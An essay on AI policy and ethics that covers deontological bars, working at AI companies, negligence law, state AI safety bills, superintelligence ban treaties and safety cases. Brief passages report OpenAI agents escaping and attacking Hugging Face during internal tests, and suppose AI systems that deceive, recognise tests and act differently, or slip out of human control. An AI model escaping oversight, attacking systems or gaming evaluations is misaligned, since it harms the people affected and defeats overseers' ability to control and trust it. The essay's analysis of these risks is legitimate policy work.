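The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a simpler test in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). He uses "deontological bar" to mean a hard-and-fast rule that limits what people may do to improve the world. People who want to pause AI suspect there is a bar against supporting AI companies, even the least irresponsible ones. Some people who work with the companies suspect there is one against certain kinds of mass campaigning, which can attract violent supporters.

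He starts from the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Someone who thinks that killing a bad leader would save thousands of lives is probably wrong. Even if that person is right, many more people believe they can make such forecasts than really can, so it is safer if nobody acts on them. This suggests something like Kant's universal-law test.

His counterexample is military disarmament. If every country abolished its army, there would be no more wars, but if only Ukraine did, it would be a disaster. So he tries a second rule, that you shouldn't be the first to break a norm that generally works. This lets Ukraine keep its army and still forbids assassination where assassination is rare. But it is hard to tell when a norm has stopped working, and people who want to break one will always find signs that it has.

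The second rule also permits too much. Suppose Scott Alexander exaggerated the merits of a very effective charity on his blog so that readers would donate. Mild misinformation is so common online that he wouldn't be breaking a working norm, but he still thinks it would be wrong. His final rule is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everybody did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that following it means cooperating while your enemy takes advantage of you. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, but it doesn't let him mislead his readers, because other bloggers' exaggerations aren't aimed at him and he won't automatically lose by being honest. He admits he can't say how much he would have to be losing before the exception applied.

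He then argues that a norm against supporting AI companies hardly exists, since tens of thousands of people already work for them. Nobody is holding back, so a new supporter wouldn't be taking advantage of anyone's restraint. He concludes that neither the companies' supporters nor the campaigners for a pause are now violating a deontological constraint. But he notes that the same reasoning would excuse a man who became a concentration camp guard because he expected to be only 90 percent as brutal as his colleagues.

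This is a serious problem, but his reasoning here is closer to his second rule than his final one. The other guards' brutality isn't aimed at the new guard, and he loses nothing to them by staying at home. The standard that forbids the misleading blog post therefore forbids him to take the job. It isn't clear that an engineer may take hers either, since engineers at other companies aren't her enemies. She could reply that the careless companies will win if all the careful people refuse, but the guard could argue in the same way that the cruellest men will run the camp if all the kinder ones refuse.

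I think the rule is wrong because it depends on what other people are doing and leaves out the victims. Ukraine's army fights people who are attacking the country, whereas the guard imprisons people who have done nothing. Other guards breaking a norm doesn't reduce what he owes the prisoners. The engineer is in a better position than the guard, because she doesn't intend to harm anyone and her company may never do so. But most of the people she helps to endanger have done nothing to her either, and they still have a claim against her even when thousands of others do the same work.

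### Does it matter what the employee believes?

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Scott Alexander, argues that no general bar against supporting AI companies could exist, because nobody would object to supporting one that used AI to help puppies. People object to helping a company that may well cause a catastrophe, so the post holds that an employee violates a bar on such help only if she believes her company is likely to cause one. Similarly, a guest who drops a glass by accident hasn't violated a rule against breaking things on purpose. A critic who thinks an engineer has misjudged the danger should tell her so, rather than accuse her of breaking a rule that depends on beliefs she doesn't hold.

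Commenters objected that a ban that applies only to those who accept it is pointless because it would restrain very few people. They argued that "Thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is short and clear, and because people with different beliefs can all follow it. The post's author replied that hardly anyone reads the commandment so literally, and that most people think it forbids murder, which already involves intent.

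Belief affects blame. An engineer who has studied the arguments and honestly thinks the risk is negligible, as Yann LeCun does, isn't knowingly endangering anyone. But an engineer's beliefs also depend on whether she has examined the arguments. If a man carries a suitcase across a border for a stranger, suspects that it contains drugs and deliberately doesn't open it, courts will often treat him as if he knew. Most people at the leading AI companies have heard their own executives say that the technology could kill everyone. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized" the stakes. For someone paid so well to build these systems, refusing to think about the risk is itself a failing, closer to negligence than to innocent error.

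A prohibition that depended only on belief would also reward people for not thinking about the risk. It would apply most strictly to employees like Carlsmith, who has spent years studying the risk and thinks it is high, and would exempt a colleague who had never read the arguments. Carlsmith can't use the defence that the post offers to others, so he has to show that his own work makes people safer, or at least doesn't add to the danger.

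### Should people shun AI workers?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks people who believe that AI threatens their children should publicly condemn those who build, fund and defend it, including safety staff whose work lends the companies respectability. If campaigners warn of extinction but stay on friendly terms with the people they think are causing it, he argues, the public will conclude that they don't mean it. He compares AI with tobacco, which kills about 8 million people a year. Working for a cigarette company carries a stigma, while working on superintelligence, which might kill 8 billion, carries very little. He also thinks that a decade of polite persuasion has failed. He would offer a way back to people who quit and tell the public what they saw.

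Some critics who agree that AI companies are committing a terrible wrong would call the work evil but not the worker, since many people who do great harm in one job would behave decently in another. They also point out that calling someone evil is hard to take back if you are mistaken, and makes her less likely to change her mind gradually. One safety researcher at OpenAI found comparisons with Nazis so offensive that he didn't want to talk to the people who made them.

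Miller is right that politeness can hide how serious an accusation is. If a friend were about to drive a bus full of children over a bridge she thought might collapse, you would bring it up even if that seemed rude. But it would be unfair to shun everyone in the industry equally, because the engineer, the safety researcher and the accountant are not equally responsible. The stigma might also drive out those who care most about being decent, since they would feel it most, and the company might then keep its least careful engineers and lose the people who would have reported a problem. Refusing to praise or recommend work that makes the models more powerful would put some pressure on the engineers while still leaving safety researchers someone outside the company to talk to.

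## Safety laws and the call for a ban: what form should a rule take?

An engineer can turn down a job at an AI company, but the company will keep building unless somebody has the power to stop it. In September 2026 OpenAI itself called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do, and its head of global affairs said the company wanted to work with Congress on them (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lawmakers can require developers to take care when they build, as the law already requires of drivers and surgeons, or they can forbid them to build.

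### What the law means by care

In English and American law, people owe a duty of care to anyone their conduct might foreseeably injure. Someone who fails to take reasonable care and injures another person is negligent and has to pay for the harm, even if he didn't notice the danger. A driver who never checks his mirror is negligent because a reasonable driver would have checked it.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be "a gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A person who should have known of the risk but didn't is only negligent.

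A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent knows about the risk, which is surely substantial. He may still be disregarding it even if he spends money on safety, because a person can take some precautions and still go ahead when he should have stopped. The dispute is mostly about whether the risk is unjustifiable. The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient, who has no safer chance of survival. That risk is substantial but justifiable. Bostrom would compare the developer to this surgeon, but most of the people at risk from AI have not consented and may have a safer chance if they wait.

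A developer might also argue that his conduct is normal because his rivals take the same risk. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar excuse in a 1932 negligence case. Two tugs without working radios had missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

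Under negligence law, victims can sue only after they have suffered harm, and extinction would leave nobody to sue. Criminal law can apply earlier. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly putting someone in danger of death is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. But a prosecutor would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt of a danger that experts dispute, so lawmakers who want to prevent a catastrophe need to write rules for developers in advance.

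### How much care is reasonable?

In 1947 Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave his barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it broke loose and sank. He suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. The owner is negligent if he leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

When a precaution lowers a risk without removing it, we multiply the possible loss by the fall in probability and compare the result with the precaution's cost. Suppose a company can spend $20 million on monitoring its AI agents, which lowers the chance of a break-in that would cost other companies $500 million from 10 percent to 2 percent. Monitoring then prevents an average loss of $40 million, so reasonable care requires it. A second monitoring system would cost another $20 million and lower the chance from 2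 percent to 1 percent. It would prevent an average loss of only $5 million, so the company may leave it out, even if it could easily afford the system and strangers will bear the loss.

Hand's formula is very demanding when the loss is everyone's life. If we value a life at $10 million, 8.2 billion lives are worth $82 quadrillion, and lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $82 billion. But the burden of a precaution also includes the benefits people lose because of it. A developer who expects AI to cure most diseases can count those cures as part of the burden, and the formula could allow almost any risk if the benefits are large enough.

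Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher in the Kantian tradition, objects to this kind of weighing in *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999). He holds that the standard of care sets fair terms between people who all want to be free to act and safe from one another. It protects each of them equally, so a man may not expose his neighbour to more danger just because he has more to gain than she has to lose.

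An English case shows the difference. In 1947 a batsman at a cricket ground in Manchester hit a ball into the road, injuring a woman named Bessie Stone. The House of Lords decided in 1951 that the club had not been negligent, because a ball had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. One of the judges, Lord Reid, added that the difficulty of preventing such accidents was irrelevant, whereas Hand would have considered the cost of a higher fence. Reid said that if the club could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, then it "should not be played there at all".

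In *Reasonableness and Risk* (2022), Gregory Keating argues that this matters most for death and other injuries that money can't repair. He thinks people should reduce significant risks of such harm even beyond the point where further precautions cost more than they save. One standard he discusses requires every feasible precaution, up to the point where more would make the activity impossible. For example, the US Supreme Court held in 1981 that the government must protect workers from cotton dust as far as feasible, without first comparing costs and benefits. If the break-in could kill somebody, say by shutting down a hospital, this standard would require the second monitoring system. A stricter standard requires people to bring the risk down to a safe level or give up the activity.

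The feasibility standard is too weak for superintelligence. If a company took every precaution short of stopping and still had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the standard would let it continue, while Lord Reid's approach would require it to stop. A duty of care can therefore amount to a ban when no amount of care makes an activity safe enough.

### The state laws

California came close to enacting such a duty. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill also forbade releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, whatever paperwork the developer had completed.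 But it set no threshold for an unreasonable risk, so a judge who followed Hand and a judge who followed Keating could have reached opposite decisions about the same model.

An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. Lawmakers changed this to "reasonable care" shortly before the final vote, after lobbying from the industry. The new wording required less of developers, because a company that has tried everything and still can't tell whether its model is dangerous has arguably taken reasonable care, even though it can't give reasonable assurance.

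Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied to the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it sets no level of risk above which they may not release a model. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with this law and with European rules. The framework covers the models OpenAI has released and some internal ones, where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. Covering internal models is useful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models OpenAI had not planned to release.

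New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that prohibition but requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

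So in both states, the clause most like a constraint was removed before any law took effect. The remaining duties are still worthwhile. A company that has to report an incident within 72 hours can't keep it quiet for weeks, and outsiders can judge the company against its published framework. But a company could publish an honest estimate that its next model has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, follow its own procedures and release the model without breaking either law.

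### What would a ban forbid?

The best-known call for the other kind of rule is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in place at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

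Both conditions are necessary, because scientists who agree that a launch is safe cannot consent to it for everyone else, and public support cannot make a dangerous system safe. One of the signatories, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But while either condition is unmet, no benefit would be large enough to justify going ahead, and in that respect the prohibition works like one of Nozick's side constraints. A conditional prohibition can still be strict, as is a surgeon's duty not to operate without consent, which ends when the patient agrees.

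The scope of the prohibition is less clear. Hardin's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement's introduction, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A developer's system could meet the first definition years before the second.

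Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more precise rule in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows which training run would produce one, the draft also limits computation. Countries would have to ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. They would report runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations in advance to a new international agency, which could monitor them and order a pause. Smaller runs would need no approval.

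Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden group of chips could not break the limit quickly.

The draft's limit is low enough to ban new models that took a tenth as much computation as chatbots already in use. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. The limit is this low because training methods improve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations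 today would need only 10²⁴ in about two years. Both proposals therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. They use the same computation limits, but their agreement would begin with the United States and China and last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps for decades. They suggest judging this by signs such as years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would instead let companies continue until government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable, and then require them to pause.

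| Rule | What it forbids | When it applies | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Whenever the risk is unreasonable | Conditional |
| RAISE Act (final version) | Operating without a published framework or incident reports | Always | Procedural |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Conditional |
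| Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty | Developing superintelligence, and training above the limit | Indefinitely, unless the parties change it | Nearly absolute |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Training above the limit, and research towards superintelligence | Until the danger is under control | Temporary |
| Existential Risk Observatory's treaty | Continuing development | Once safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable | Conditional |

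Even the strictest of these, Yudkowsky and Soares's draft, isn't absolute in the philosophers' sense. It would let the agency authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine. It would also let a country withdraw, with a year's notice, if extraordinary events endangered its "supreme interests". This withdrawal clause resembles the exception a threshold deontologist would make. But withdrawing wouldn't free a country from the prohibition. It would have to give up its large groups of chips, and the remaining members could still attack it if it started building superintelligence.

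### Enforcing a ban, and paying for it

A ban that only careful countries obeyed would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both proposals therefore allow sanctions against countries that break the rules and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on their data centres.

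The draft relies on a right of self-defence to justify force against a country that never signed the treaty. The country need not have consented, just as the policeman who stops the surgeon from killing her patient doesn't need her to have agreed to the law. I worry more about how little evidence the draft requires. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would be fair grounds for an inspection or a fine, but much weaker grounds for a bombing, since the people in the building might be training a large model to forecast the weather. The draft requires that force be necessary and proportionate and that attackers try to spare civilians. To satisfy a deontologist, it should also require direct evidence of what the developer was building.

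Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would deprive people of some of AI's benefits, though it would let them keep using existing models and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the Statement, argues that we can get the most from AI without superintelligence. He may be right about many diseases, but nobody knows whether specialised tools could do everything Bostrom hopes for, such as reversing ageing. If they can't, some people who might have lived for centuries would die during a long ban.

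A ban would also concentrate power. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each could block any decision. Yudkowsky and Soares would give the council 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. In their version, the agency could also monitor where AI researchers live and work, including those who have stopped working on a banned topic.

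Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer a ban overall, but it doesn't address the complaint of a researcher who has broken no rule and finds inspectors asking her neighbours about her. The government can ask her to accept some supervision, as it does with nuclear scientists, but it owes her a narrow rule, a way to appeal and an end to the supervision once she is no longer a risk.

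### Winning a ban through accidents or unrest

Governments currently have little interest in such rules. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have suggested that AI accidents could change that. If safety researchers prevent every small accident, the public may stay complacent until a fatal one. In their view, it might therefore be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

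In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to greatly increase the chance of serious harm for a goal that might never be achieved and might not be necessary. In practice, an accident would also have to be frightening enough to cause a ban but not so bad that the ban came too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning.

They would use unemployment instead. If AI took many people's jobs quickly, unions around the world might demand a ban. Slow automation would be less useful, because workers would find new jobs or blame themselves. So they suggest that campaigners might temporarily support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", they write. They call the strategy ethically dubious, but less so than using accidents. Their reasons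 are that firms may normally replace workers with machines if they give fair notice, and that automation benefits nearly everyone in the long run.

I don't think that comparison works. A factory owner who buys a machine doesn't need his former workers to suffer and would be glad if they all found better jobs the next day, whereas the campaigners' plan would fail if that happened. The campaigners would be using the workers' suffering for a purpose the workers hadn't agreed to, which on Quinn's account is direct agency and harder to justify than harm caused as a side effect. The plan may also require secrecy. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that it could defeat itself if the public found out that one group of campaigners had been speeding up job losses while another organised the people who lost their jobs.

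It is still acceptable to campaign after an accident that one tried to prevent. When a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers in 1911, reformers used the public's anger to win better safety laws, and they wronged nobody by doing so. A reformer who had known about the locked doors and kept quiet, in the hope of a fire, would have shared the blame for the deaths. Critics of OpenAI may likewise cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for new laws, but they may not hide a weakness in its defences in the hope of a worse attack.

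### Who has to prove what?

The difference between a duty of care and a ban depends partly on who has to prove that a system is safe. In a negligence suit, the victim normally has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under the Statement's prohibition, a developer may not build a system until scientists broadly agree that doing so is safe. A duty of care that required developers to prove safety before each step would forbid the same systems as a conditional ban, as long as nobody could do so.

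Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power supply this kind of proof in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for AI into four groups. A developer could argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop one, or that the system can be trusted even though it could do harm. The fourth kind of argument, for much more powerful systems, relies on the advice of other AI systems that have earned trust.

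OpenAI took up the idea after its agents' escapes. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This is a little weaker than requiring a safety case. OpenAI hopes the documents will eventually reach that standard, which it calls an "aspirational north star", but warns that AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Still, asking for the argument before training rather than before release is an important change, since the July attack happened during internal tests.

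卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, finds some good features in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. After the training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't answer an urgent safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. By November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release.

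But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company can change the guidelines, as Anthropic changed its pledge to pause. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi is unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thinks following them fully would be a great improvement. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That would make the judges somewhat more independent of the developer, but not much more if the developers choose them.

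Altman and Brockman's November proposal would extend the same burden to the whole industry. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that every company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each agreed level of ability. They suggest measuring ability at first by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that companies can't easily compare these scores, and that the scores miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

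### What could count as proof?

Testing can't provide the proof on its own. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that a system's failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, we would need about 3,000 safe trials to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, and about three million to rule out one above one in a million. Even then, we would learn little about a system that recognises a test and behaves differently outside it, and we can't run any trials in which failure means extinction.

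No theory of AI is as well tested as the physics behind the Trinity calculations, so the most convincing safety case is that a system is too weak to do much damage, as a calculator is. A company can support that claim by giving the system as much help as possible and showing that it still fails at the necessary steps. This becomes harder as models improve. The company can then argue for a while that its controls are strong enough, if outsiders attack them and fail to break them, but this argument weakens when the system is better at finding flaws than its testers. Nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence can be trusted.

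A deontologist should require developers to prove that a superintelligence is safe before they build it, even if they object that it is unfair to demand a proof nobody can give. If someone wants to store explosives under a block of flats, the difficulty of measuring their stability doesn't excuse him from showing that they are stable, because the people upstairs would bear the risk. The proof for superintelligence would have to show that the risk is below a limit that takes account of how many people would die, but it wouldn't have to exclude every conceivable risk.

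Some writers would make developers prove even more. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence is dangerous in itself, so even a well-aligned AI would be dangerous. He points out that horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted over 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and already threaten themselves. He draws on deontology and the precautionary principle to argue for a "duty of caution", which includes making sure that any new intelligent beings can flourish. His evidence is weak because he picks lineages that survived, and most species without general intelligence have died out. Altman and Brockman give a better reason for a similar conclusion, arguing that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. If so, a safety case would have to show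 more than that the system had good goals.

The precautionary principle is the most familiar rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. That version doesn't assign the burden of proof. A stronger one, which a group of scientists and activists drew up at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, places it on whoever proposes the activity.

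The standard objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which Cass Sunstein developed in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids everything, including precautions. The principle forbids building AI because AI might kill everyone, but it also seems to forbid a ban, because a ban might leave millions to die of diseases that AI could help cure.

Stephen Gardiner has replied that the principle should apply only under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option offers, and the other option must have possible outcomes they could not accept. The first and last conditions fit superintelligence well. The second fits a healthy woman of 20 better than a man dying of cancer, who cares a great deal about what AI might do for him, so the two would still disagree.

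A deontologist can also answer Sunstein with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The burden of proof falls first on the developer, who would be creating a new threat. The government must also show that the systems it bans are the ones that create the danger, because it is using force and may be blocking a rescue.
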